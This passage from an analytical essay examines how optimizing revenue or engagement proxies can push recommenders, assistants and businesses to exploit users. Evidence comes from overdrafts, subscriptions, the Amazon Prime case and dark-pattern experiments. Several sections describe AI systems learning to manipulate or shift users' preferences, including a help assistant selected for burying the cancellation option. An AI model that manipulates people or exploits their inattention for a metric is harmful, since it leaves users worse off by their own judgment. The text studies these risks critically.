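Compact here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the person's utility stays at u or above, so ever larger gains on the proxy can't make up for ever larger losses elsewhere. This holds, for example, if utility and the constraint are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive minimum, and the utility gained per unit of cost tends toward zero, without ever rising, as an attribute grows.

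Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and quality start at 2, and that diversity and well-being start at about 6.8. Total utility is then 17.6. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and quality, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, so an operator who saw real benefits early on could not tell from the metric when utility began to fall.

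For a subscriber, the attributes that customer lifetime value omits could be money saved from unwanted payments and freedom from regret. Removing the reminder lowers both and raises revenue, as the first theorem would predict. The second theorem's extreme conclusion applies less readily, because a forgotten $10 subscription can cost only $10 a month. A system that arranges loans or encourages gambling could cause far larger losses.

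The model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute never lowers an included one. The surprise $5 charge breaks this assumption, because customers who resented it left sooner and lifetime revenue fell.

### How short-term training can produce long-run strategies

Rewarding only immediate results may not avoid the problem, because training usually takes place inside an outer loop in which people or software compare versions of a system, adjust settings and retrain.

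Suppose a company trains five versions of a help assistant, each only to earn a good rating at the end of a chat. One happens to mention cancellation last in its list of options, and customers rate it as highly as the others. After six months, the company keeps the version with the highest profit per customer. The company has then selected for results over six months, even though it trained each version with a horizon of one chat. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that retraining and tuning might push recommender systems toward manipulative strategies in this way.

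Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the idea with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. Training counted only the current round, so the learner should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and varies their settings at random. In large populations, learners often came to cooperate. Cooperating raises a learner's score only in the next round, so the one-round horizon should have ruled it out.

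Even without an outer loop, a short horizon didn't always prevent cooperation. A Q-learning system that placed no value on future rewards still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so when earlier cooperation raised its reward, it was usually cooperating again, and it attributed the reward to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices could change both what users liked and which users stayed. Every ten steps, they selected among 20 learners for accuracy in predicting clicks. Selection made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed more. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused larger changes than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller changes when it was below.

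Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists, one that a learner would discover with enough capacity and training, and one that it acts on. In their game, larger populations and more frequent selection made far-sighted behavior more common. A company that compares five assistants twice a year applies much weaker selection pressure than one whose software continually tests thousands of variants.

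Some recent work on chatbots calls for longer horizons. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate satisfaction can sacrifice people's long-term welfare, including their cognitive abilities and relationships. This is compatible with the case against long-run profit metrics, because welfare and profit are different quantities. But *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, points out that developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. It also lists retention goals among the pressures that reinforce pleasing users in the short term. An operator that lengthens the horizon using the data it already has may therefore optimize retention instead of welfare.

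### When a system changes what people want

If exploitation means leaving people worse off by their own informed judgment, it is hard to say whether a system that changes their judgment exploits them. Bob would object to the conspiracy theories before his conversion and ask for more of them afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no single strategy is best by the standards of every person Bob could become. We can't use his ratings to decide whether his earlier or later judgment is right. He might have given the same ratings after a welcome change, such as if the system had introduced him to opera instead.

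They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find problems with all of them:

| What the system maximizes | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's ratings as events happen | Rewards converting Bob |
| The user's final judgment of everything | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that wins approval at the end pays |
| Satisfaction of the user's initial preferences | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
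| Satisfaction of the preferences the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better ones |
| Ratings as events happen, without altering how preferences develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Only the immediate rating | Can still reward clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction of one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgment and can still lead the user away from those preferences |
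| Improvements that every possible version of the user prefers to the system doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Even a system that follows a user's original wishes can change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes the satisfaction of his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

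The difficulty doesn't affect every kind of exploitation. Someone who forgets a subscription doesn't want the charge before, during or after the months of paying for it. Habits and tastes are harder to judge because the user's preferences can change. After a year with an app, a user may spend three hours a day on it and sincerely say that she is glad to. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for gradually shifting people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions, so that the system then appears to serve their wishes. Giving this user all the facts wouldn't settle whether the app has harmed her, because it has helped shape how she weighs them.

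*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how much a system may change someone's preferences, both at each step and in total over a period. This avoids having to decide which version of a person is right, but someone still has to set the caps and choose a baseline for comparison. The caps also wouldn't restore the missing reminder, because its absence affects a subscriber's attention without changing any preference.

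### Objections to the argument

Systems are often built to influence people, as when a collision alarm changes what drivers do or a mathematics tutor changes what students believe. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues note that if all intentional influence counted as manipulation, the tutor would be manipulative too. Albanie and colleagues add that even the energy drink might help the tired student get a better grade. These points are consistent with the argument here, which is only that a system's reward may be the same for helpful and harmful influence.

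Another objection is that real systems aren't good enough at long-run optimization. Pinterest's engineers found return visits too sparse and delayed to train on well, and a recommender would have to lose many clicks before it learned that polarizing people brings more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. The deep-learning versions that companies use lack that guarantee and might settle on a safe strategy instead.

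This objection is convincing for elaborate manipulation that takes many steps, but much less so for the missing reminder, a single change that an operator could discover by comparing two groups of subscribers for long enough. Language models may need even less experimentation, because they can pick up manipulative behavior from their training text.

A competent system might also learn that manipulation backfires, as the surprise charge did. Clickbait backfires in the same way in a model by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, so a system with a long enough horizon avoids it, while one with a one-step horizon always chooses it. But they conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

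Evidence from real platforms is limited, partly because outside researchers rarely get access to the systems. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that their recommenders may have learned to promote them. They caution that supply and demand probably also played a part. A recommender also needs only a short horizon to manipulate users in this way.

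## Field evidence on bank overdrafts and subscriptions

Outside researchers have had better access to bank and card records than to recommender systems. These records cover overdraft fees and automatically renewing subscriptions, two common ways to earn money from customers' inattention. People, rather than learning systems, may well have set most of the terms, but the records still show how much money a system could make from that inattention if an operator directed it to raise long-run revenue.

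### How overdraft fees arise and who pays them

An overdraft happens when a payment would take an account below zero. The bank can decline the payment, sometimes charging a fee for nonsufficient funds, or it can make the payment and charge an overdraft fee. Among large US banks and credit unions that still charged overdraft fees in 2023, the median fee was $35, according to *Overdraft and Nonsufficient Fund Fees* (2023), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. A customer who overdraws by $50, pays a $34 fee and restores the balance three days later has in effect taken a loan at an annual rate of more than 8,000%, although the rate is that high partly because the loan is so short.

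The order in which a bank processes payments also affects how many fees it collects. Suppose an account holds $100 and the customer makes payments of $20, $30, $40 and $95 on the same day. If the bank processes the smallest first, only the $95 payment overdraws the account, and the customer pays one fee. If it processes the largest first, the other three overdraw the account, and the customer pays three fees. *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention* (Stango and Zinman, 2011) reports that many large American banks processed payments from largest to smallest.

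Overdraft fees fit the pattern of the hotel with a hidden parking charge, with the account as the base good and the overdraft as the add-on. During the 2000s, American banks came to rely less on monthly account fees and more on charges for particular services. Overdraft fees grew to about three-quarters of what banks earned from service charges on deposit accounts.

The 20 largest consumer banks still collected $4 billion in overdraft fees in 2025, 4.2% more than in 2023, and JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo collected about half of that. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, compiled these figures from the banks' regulatory filings (NCLC, 2026). It estimates the total for all banks and credit unions at $12.4 billion, including fees for declined payments, but this assumes that the whole industry grew as fast as the top 20. *Surveying The Changing Overdraft Fee Landscape*, by Bates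 White, reports a much lower total from the filings themselves, $6.1 billion for 2024. Capital One, Citibank and Ally charge no overdraft fees, so a large bank can evidently operate without them.

A small share of customers pays most overdraft fees. At several large banks that the CFPB (2017) studied, the 9% of accounts with more than ten overdraft or nonsufficient-funds incidents in a year paid 79% of all such fees. Lower-income households are also more likely to pay them. In the CFPB's 2023 survey, 34% of people with household incomes below $65,000 lived in a household that had paid one of these fees in the past year, compared with about 10% of those with incomes above $175,000.

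The same survey asked people whether their household's latest overdraft had surprised them. Of those whose households had paid any overdraft fee, 43% said it had, 35% had thought it possible and 22% had expected it. The answers depended heavily on how often people overdrew:

| Overdraft fees in the past year | Surprised by the latest overdraft | No credit available on a credit card |
|---|---|---|
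| 1 to 3 | 51% | 32% |
| More than 10 | 16% | 49% |

The theory of shrouded fees therefore seems to describe many of the people who pay better than it describes most of the money. Occasional overdrafters are often surprised, but frequent overdrafters pay most of the fees, and few of them are surprised. (The survey and the account records come from different years and count fees differently, so this comparison is rough.)

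Some frequent overdrafters may be buying a loan that they want. Stango and Zinman point out that paying a $34 fee to complete a $20 purchase is rational if the purchase is worth at least $54 to the customer and no cheaper money is available. Money's *Despite Reforms, Overdraft Fees Are Still Plaguing Low-Income Americans* describes a survey by the nonprofit Financial Health Network in which 60% of overdrafters said they would rather pay the fee than have the bank decline the payment. Among people who overdrew at least ten times a year, 35% said their last overdraft was intentional. The ABA Banking Journal reports that in a survey commissioned by the American Bankers Association, which represents banks, 77% of customers who had paid an overdraft fee were glad that the bank had covered the payment.

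A customer can be glad that an overdraft covered the rent and still have overpaid for the loan. About half of the heaviest overdrafters in the CFPB survey had some credit left on a card. Using it would probably have been much cheaper, though it may not have been available on the day they needed it. Stango and Zinman's earlier work found that people with both a checking account and a credit card could have avoided more than half of their overdraft fees by using money or credit they already had. Fee records alone don't show whether a customer had no better option or forgot about the card.

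### Survey questions that changed behavior

If people overdraw because they aren't thinking about the fee, reminding them of it should reduce overdrafts, even if the reminder contains no new information. Stango and Zinman (2014) tested this with data from a market research company that paid people for access to their bank accounts.

The data cover 7,448 people with an active checking account between 2006 and 2008. About half paid at least one overdraft fee. Nearly everyone came close at times. Even among people who never overdrew, the available balance dropped below $100 in 56% of months, so avoiding the fee took some care as well as money.

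The company occasionally invited its panelists to take online surveys about household finance. Six of the 21 surveys mentioned overdrafts. In five of those, overdraft questions made up at most 5% of the survey and covered topics like whether the person had overdraft protection. None of them gave people information about their own account's terms. The invitation didn't reveal the topic, so people couldn't choose a survey because it was about overdrafts. Stango and Zinman compared each person's behavior after different surveys, allowing for the possibility that people take more surveys when their finances are changing.

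Among people who sometimes overdrew, 30% paid a fee in a typical month. In a month when they took a survey that mentioned overdrafts, that share was 3.7 percentage points lower, though this result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each such survey taken during the previous two years lowered it by a further 1.7 points, and the statistical evidence for this effect was stronger. People reduced their overdrafts by making fewer debit card payments and canceling automatic withdrawals, with little sign that they kept more money in the account. Questions about unrelated topics, such as gift cards and car loans, had no detectable effect.

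This is good evidence for one premise of the theory, that many customers don't have the fee in mind when they spend. Learning the price can't easily explain the result, because nearly all the surveys left it out. But the lasting effect depends on how long one assumes a survey matters. When Stango and Zinman counted surveys over one year, or over a person's whole time on the panel, the estimates were smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also found no clear reduction in the number of fees or the total amount people paid, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. The surveys may have helped occasional overdrafters and done little for the small group that pays most of the fees.

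The study also cannot establish that people were better off for overdrawing less. Some may have gone without purchases they wanted, or paid less attention to something else that mattered. Stango and Zinman warn against drawing conclusions about welfare.

### Text messages from a Turkish bank

*Unshrouding*, by Alan, Cemalcilar and other economists working with Yapi Kredi, a large Turkish bank, describes an experiment that helps answer whether a bank would gain from telling customers the price of overdrafts. Yapi Kredi ran the experiment by text message in late 2012 on 108,000 customers who had an overdraft facility but hadn't used it in the previous three months. The bank wanted these customers to use their overdrafts more.

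Overdrafts at Yapi Kredi cost 60% a year in interest, more than credit cards usually did. When customers logged in, Turkish banks typically highlighted an "available" balance that included the overdraft, so an account with 100 lira of the customer's own money and a 500 lira overdraft limit would appear to hold 600. To find the interest rate, customers had to go through several screens or contact customer service. Banks advertised overdrafts to existing customers, sometimes at a discount, without giving the interest rate.

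In mid-September, the bank randomly divided the customers into six equal groups. Three groups got a message offering half off their overdraft interest. One of these got only that offer, another also got a discount for using a debit card, and the third also got a discount for setting up automatic bill payments. The fourth group got a message that reminded them they had an overdraft facility and gave its limit but not its price. Of the last two groups, one got only the debit card offer and the other got only the bill payment offer, with no mention of overdrafts. The bank also randomly varied how often it repeated the messages and for how long.

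Customers offered half-price overdrafts were 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw during the experiment than those who were only reminded that overdrafts were available. This suggests that some customers didn't already know what overdrafts cost, because halving a price they knew should have led them to overdraw at least as much. Customers who got only the reminder were 0.9 points more likely to overdraw than those whose messages didn't mention overdrafts. In the whole sample, 31% overdrew.

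Alan and colleagues conclude that mentioning the price, even a reduced one, reminded customers that overdrafts cost money, while mentioning availability reminded them that the money was there. But the availability reminder itself raised overdrafts by 0.9 points, so customers offered half-price overdrafts overdrew only about 0.3 points less than customers who heard nothing about overdrafts. The discount surprisingly failed to attract borrowers, though it didn't drive many away. When the offer came without a debit card or bill payment discount, the difference from the reminder was only 0.7 points and could have been chance.

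There are other possible explanations, such as that customers might have distrusted an offer that looked too good to be true. Alan and colleagues reply that distrust wouldn't explain why the reminder increased overdrafts, and that customers who got the discount offer didn't cut back on the bank's other services. A cleaner test would have stated the 60% rate without a discount, but Yapi Kredi thought such a message was too far from normal practice to send.

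This experiment supports the theory of shrouded fees more directly than the American surveys do, because it bears on what a bank would gain from open pricing. A bank that cut its price and advertised the cut would have earned less from each overdraft without selling more of them. But the customers already had accounts, so the experiment couldn't show whether open pricing would have attracted customers from rival banks, which is where Gabaix and Laibson's argument about competition applies.

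If the bank had left the choice of message to software that learned from overdraft revenue, the software would probably have chosen the reminder, sent it repeatedly and left the price out. It could have done this using only the results of the six groups, without any information about what customers understood.

Both studies also bear on how fast customers learn. In Turkey, the effects of the messages were no longer statistically detectable about two months after the campaign ended, and a single message had no clear effect. The American surveys seemed to affect customers for up to two years, but 54% of people in that study who paid an overdraft fee in one month paid another in the next. A shortage of money could explain much of that repetition, but the studies offer little support for the idea that customers learn from one unpleasant bill to avoid the next.

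### When a new card forces a decision

Payment records alone don't show whether subscribers want a service or have forgotten about it, as with the $10 service described earlier. To tell these subscribers apart, researchers need a moment when doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it.

Einav and colleagues found such a moment in the replacement of payment cards. When a card expires or is stolen, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new card details, or the subscription ends. The timing has little to do with how much the customer likes the service. If all subscribers were attentive and wanted the service, replacing the card should make little difference to cancellations.

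Einav and colleagues used data from a large American card network, covering August 2017 to December 2021. They chose ten services with at least 500,000 subscribers each in the data, in categories including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers. Their agreement with the network barred them from naming the services, so they used the labels A to J. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, all on accounts whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

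Services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month for two months around a card replacement. The jump appeared in all ten services and was about as large after 18 months as after 6. Service I lost very few subscribers before the replacement, then more than 30% of its original subscribers around it.

Einav and colleagues checked whether people had moved their subscriptions to a different card while waiting for the new one. Grocery and gas spending on the same accounts recovered completely after the replacement, so people hadn't abandoned the cards.

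### Two explanations of inertia

To work out what inertia was worth to the sellers, Einav and colleagues built two simple models. Both describe a subscriber by v, the monthly value of the service to that person minus its price. It starts above zero, since otherwise the person wouldn't have signed up, and then changes from month to month:

v(this month) = ρ × v(last month) + a random shock

If ρ is close to 1, people's liking for the service is fairly stable. If ρ is well below 1, the initial enthusiasm fades.

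In the inattention model, a subscriber thinks about the subscription in any given month with probability λ, and cancels if the service is now worth less than its price. In other months the subscription renews unnoticed. When the payment card changes, every subscriber thinks about the subscription. In the switching-cost model, subscribers always think about it, but acting is a nuisance they would pay κ to avoid. In an ordinary month, they cancel only if the service is worth less than its price by more than κ. When the card changes, staying takes effort, so they stay only if the service is worth more than its price by at least κ.

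The inattention and switching-cost models fit the data about equally well for half of the services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the rest. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, but describe the evidence as circumstantial. Part of that evidence is that the switching-cost model requires some implausibly large switching costs. For three services, the nuisance of canceling would have to be at least three times what the average new subscriber gains from the service in a month. Einav and colleagues also cite a consumer survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions.

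Gym members are also slow to cancel, though forgetting may not be the main cause. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members with automatically renewing contracts waited a long time before canceling, which fits their theory that members misjudge their own self-control. A member who hasn't gone for two months may keep paying because she is sure she will start again next week, and reminding her of the charge would do little.

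### What inertia is worth to a seller

Einav and colleagues then used the models to simulate ten years of payments from the same new subscribers, with and without inertia. On average across the ten services, inertia raised the seller's revenue by 87% in the inattention model and by 120% in the switching-cost model. Roughly speaking, it doubled revenue. The differences between services were enormous, as these five show:

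| Service | Chance of paying attention in a month | Extra revenue, inattention model | Extra revenue, switching-cost model | Extra revenue if subscribers must choose every six months (inattention model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 14% | 17% | 11% |
| E | 13% | 40% | 56% | 21% |
| A | 11% | 110% | 149% | 55% |
| I | 4.5% | 116% | 213% | 55% |
| B | 18% | 230% | 259% | 134% |
| Average of all ten | 18% | 87% | 120% | 49% |

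These differences depend on how much subscribers value a service as well as how often they pay attention. Subscribers to services A and E pay attention about equally often, but inertia is worth nearly three times as much to A, because new subscribers to E value it well above its price and most of them take a long time to stop wanting it. Service B is the extreme case, since its subscribers barely consider it worth the price when they sign up, and their interest fades. With full attention they would stay for 3.9 months on average, but they stay for 14.2. About 70% of B's revenue therefore comes from inertia, compared with 12% of G's.

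B already keeps its subscribers more than three times as long as they want to stay. An operator that tracked only average subscription length could not tell this. It would see 23.8 months at G and 14.2 at B, and might conclude that B should work on retention.

The people who lose most may be those who can least afford it. Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of customers who had ever used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. In the inattention model, inertia more than tripled revenue from these customers and raised revenue from everyone else by 87%. The estimate for this small group varies a lot between services. They found no meaningful differences by the demographics of customers' neighborhoods.

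### How far to trust the doubling

The estimate rests on some strong assumptions, which don't all bias it in the same direction. It assumes that a change in inertia would not affect who signs up or the price they pay. But some people avoid automatic renewal because they expect to forget to cancel, as a newspaper experiment discussed in the next section found. A seller that lost its inattentive subscribers might also change its price. Einav and colleagues expect both effects to make the true figure lower than the estimate.

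The simulation also assumes that people who cancel never return. In the data, about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back within the study period. Some of those people presumably wanted the service all along and hadn't got around to entering the new card number. On the other hand, some sellers receive new card details automatically, so not every card replacement forces a decision. If only three-quarters of subscribers had to decide, the average gain from inertia in the inattention model would be 108% instead of 87%.

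It is less clear whether the extra revenue measures harm. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. He writes that this is bad, but how bad is unclear because it depends on why they don't cancel. Automatic renewal is also convenient. Without it, a subscriber who wants a newspaper every day for ten years would have to confirm the subscription 120 times, and card records don't measure the value of avoiding that.

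Einav and colleagues simulated a rule ending subscriptions that customers don't actively renew at regular intervals. In the inattention model, requiring renewal every two years would remove only about 8% of the extra revenue, and requiring it every year would remove about 23%. Requiring it every six months would remove a little under half, and the result is similar in the switching-cost model. Monthly renewal would remove all of it, but if canceling and renewing are a nuisance, subscribers would face it twelve times a year. For digital services, Einav and colleagues suggest asking only people who have stopped using the service to renew. That would spare active users, but it requires usage data, which the study lacked.

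### Amazon Prime

Card records can't show why a seller made its subscription hard to notice or hard to leave. Finding out requires documents from inside the company. Some came out in a lawsuit over Prime, Amazon's paid membership, which renews automatically.

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The case concerned dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't make if the options were presented plainly. According to Fortune (2025), the agency alleged that some buttons for completing a purchase also enrolled the customer in Prime without making this clear. To cancel, customers had to get through several pages of options, a process Amazon internally called "Iliad", after Homer's epic poem.

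In internal documents, Amazon employees called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer", the FTC reported. In its amended complaint, the agency put the number of people enrolled unknowingly at about 35 million. It also said that Amazon's documents often referred to "accidental" sign-ups, according to Willkie (2025), a law firm. Amazon answered that its designs and disclosures met or exceeded industry standards and that most customers found the process clear.

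The documents show that people at Amazon knew about unwanted sign-ups. The evidence that a metric kept the designs in place is weaker, and comes mainly from a 2022 Business Insider investigation. According to a summary in *Amazon settles $2.5B FTC case after Business Insider exposé on Prime practices* (Drecksler, 2025), the investigation reported that Amazon knew customers found its design confusing but abandoned fixes to preserve growth. If that account is right, managers rather than an algorithm faced the choice between the better product and the missing reminder, and they rejected a version of the service that served customers better because it would have slowed subscriber growth.

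Shortly before the FTC's case against Amazon went to trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before telling them the terms of Prime, as MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025) reported. A jury trial began on September 22, 2025, and the two sides settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict on the remaining claims, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Without admitting wrongdoing, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to change how people join and leave Prime.

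Amazon's refunds relied on information that payment records lack. Customers who had joined Prime through certain offers and then used few of its benefits would be refunded automatically, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Low use is an imperfect sign that someone didn't want a subscription, since people may pay for a benefit in case they need it. But Amazon had this information throughout, and a company that wanted to find its unwilling subscribers could have used it the same way long before a court order.

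Intent was visible in this case because employees had written down their misgivings. Amazon executives argued that they had no fair warning that "the ordinary performance of their jobs" could make them personally liable, but the court rejected that argument, Courthouse News reported. A company that left the same decisions to automated tests might have no written misgivings to find. The software would keep whichever checkout page produced the most members, and nobody would need to ask why it worked.

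## Experiments on manipulative design and its long-run effects

An automated test of Amazon's checkout page would have compared sign-ups under different designs, probably over a few days or weeks. Researchers have run similar comparisons, assigning designs at random so that any later difference in behavior comes from the design or from chance. Card records and court documents can't rule out other causes in this way. Most of these experiments last minutes or days, but a few followed people for months, long enough to show when measuring outcomes over a longer period protects users.

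### Plain, mild and aggressive designs

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered American adults an identity-theft protection service that didn't exist. Participants first answered questions about privacy, then read that the service would be free for six months and would charge a monthly fee after that. They believed their own money was at stake until the researchers told them the truth at the end.

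Each participant saw one of three versions, chosen at random. In the plain version, people could simply accept or decline. The mild version labeled the accept button as recommended. To decline, people had to choose "Other options", state that they didn't want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people couldn't skip for several seconds, and ended with a question whose wording made it unclear which button meant no.

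The acceptance rate was 11.3% with the plain version, 25.8% with the mild one and 41.9% with the aggressive one. The aggressive version caused a strong backlash, but the mild version did not. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately. Three worked especially well: hiding information such as the price in small print, asking trick questions, and making it slower to refuse than to accept.

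If every sign-up were worth the same, an operator would choose the aggressive version. But annoyed customers may leave sooner, and the mild version would earn more if the backlash cut the value of each aggressive sign-up by more than 38%. Returning to the plain version is harder to justify on revenue alone, because the mild version earns more as long as its extra sign-ups bring in any money and the people who would have joined anyway don't mind the design. An operator that measured revenue over a longer period might therefore switch from the aggressive version to the mild one, but not to the plain one. The experiment can't confirm this because it ended before anyone could have received a bill.

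University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment in which Strahilevitz and others built a realistic imitation of a video streaming service. More than 1,700 people signed up and made six choices about their privacy. The researchers told half of them to protect their privacy as much as possible. Some participants then saw designs that nagged them to reconsider, made important information less prominent, preselected the less private option or required extra clicks to refuse. Several of these designs led people to give up more privacy, even those told to protect it. The designs also worked on people of all incomes, ages and education levels, so the earlier difference by education may not hold for every kind of design.

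Such designs are common. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues wrote a program that browsed shopping sites much as a customer would. It found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the 11,286 English-language sites it checked, according to the summary in *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). That was probably an undercount even in 2019, because the program searched for telltale text, which missed designs that rely on color or layout, and never bought anything, so it couldn't encounter obstacles to cancellation. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, so a shop can adopt one without inventing or testing it.

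### Fees that appear at checkout

An experiment on the ticket resale site StubHub involved several million people spending their own money. StubHub adds mandatory fees of roughly 15% to the price of a ticket. Until the fall of 2015, it included these fees in the first price visitors saw. It then randomly showed some visitors the full price from the start and others a lower price, with the fees added at checkout.

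*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports that visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase, which implies that the average purchase was about 6% larger. They also chose better seats than they would have if they had seen the full price from the start, and this accounts for at least 28% of the difference in revenue. Clickstream records show that showing fees late made prices harder to compare, and sellers responded by listing better tickets.

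This is a milder version of the hotel's parking charge, because customers saw the fee before they completed a purchase and could still close the page if they disliked it.

Blake and colleagues found that the effects of showing fees late continued beyond the first purchase and extended even to experienced users. StubHub later showed fees late to everyone.

### Notice, trace and leave

Longer experiments suggest that a long-run metric discourages a company from harming people only if they notice the harm, trace it to the company, and can leave or at least withhold whatever the metric counts. If any of these conditions is missing, the company loses little by continuing, however long a period the metric covers.

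In the $10 subscription example, which used assumed numbers, the surprise charge met all three conditions and the missing reminder did not meet the first. Google, a European newspaper and a group of economists have each collected real data on similar questions.

### How Google measured what its users learn

Suppose a search page shows two advertisements and people click on one in 10% of searches. Adding two weaker advertisements immediately raises that to 12%, so a two-week experiment would show a gain of 20%. But over several months, people learn that the advertisements are often poor and become 25% less likely to click, which lowers the rate to 9%, below the original 10%.

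Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, set out to measure this kind of learning in Google's search advertising. They call a decrease in people's inclination to click on ads "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness". Both are hard to measure because adding ads to a page also changes the number of clicks directly, before anyone has learned anything.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) summarizes two ways to measure how users learn from the advertisements they see. Google can show extra advertisements to a random group of users for several months, then give them the same page as everyone else. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click comes from what people learned earlier. However, people start to unlearn as soon as the pages match. Google can avoid this by comparing users who have had the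 extra advertisements for months with users randomly picked to get them for that day only. Both groups see the same page, so a difference in clicks reflects what the first group learned over those months.

The quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on drove both blindness and sightedness. Quality here covers how relevant an advertisement is and how good the page it links to is. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the study, explains that quantity matters too, because a page with more advertisements has to include weaker ones, which lowers the average quality. Hohnhold and colleagues used their results to predict long-run effects from measures available within a short experiment. Google then halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages and gave quality more weight in the auction that decides which advertisements appear. The researchers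 concluded that a business that attends to users' satisfaction could show fewer advertisements without a long-run loss to the business, and possibly with a gain.

This is the best evidence that a longer horizon can help users, and it meets all the conditions of the test. A person who clicks on a poor advertisement notices within seconds and knows that it came from the search page. She can then ignore the advertisements and keep using the search results, so she loses nothing by responding and Google loses a click.

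The same method would miss a harm that people discover later or blame on someone else. A person who buys an overpriced insurance policy through an advertisement might discover the overpricing only after making a claim, and would probably blame the insurer. Her habit of clicking on Google's advertisements might not change, in which case even a year-long experiment would record the click as a success.

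Platforms also use holdout groups to find slow effects that separate tests miss. Facebook and similar companies run thousands of tests a day, and they keep a random set of users who receive none of the changes. Comparing these users with everyone else reveals the combined long-run effect of many changes too small to detect individually. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a presentation by the economist Avinash Collis, uses a Facebook holdout group that saw no ads for nine years. These users valued Facebook about as much as users who had seen ads throughout. Either the ads bothered people little or they brought benefits that made up for it, so they caused no large hidden loss of goodwill. This result required asking people what Facebook was worth to them, which a holdout comparison of clicks or revenue doesn't do.

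### A newspaper's automatic renewal

In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) report an almost two-year experiment on subscriptions. Unlike the card-replacement records described earlier, which cover only people who had already subscribed, the experiment also includes people who saw an offer and turned it down.

The newspaper, a large European daily, randomly assigned trial offers to 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall between May and August 2018. The trial lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. For half of the offers, the subscription renewed automatically after the trial unless the reader canceled; for the rest, it ended unless the reader chose to continue. In both cases, the price after the trial was €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month. Subscribers could cancel only by phone, letter, email, or contact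 page. A technical error spoiled one of the eight combinations, so the main analysis covers the other seven.

Offering automatic renewal instead of automatic cancellation had these effects, counting every kind of subscription the newspaper sold:

| Outcome | Effect of offering automatic renewal |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Days subscribed, in the first months after the trial | about 20% to 38% more |
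| Days subscribed, from about a year after the trial | fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any time in the 20 months after the trial | 7% fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any time, trial included | 23% fewer |
| Total revenue per reader who saw an offer | about 2.5 cents more, not statistically significant |

Many readers evidently foresaw that they might forget to cancel. Charging €0.99 for the trial reduced subscriptions during that period by only 9%. Miller and colleagues roughly estimate that automatic renewal put off as many people as a price increase of about €4 would have.

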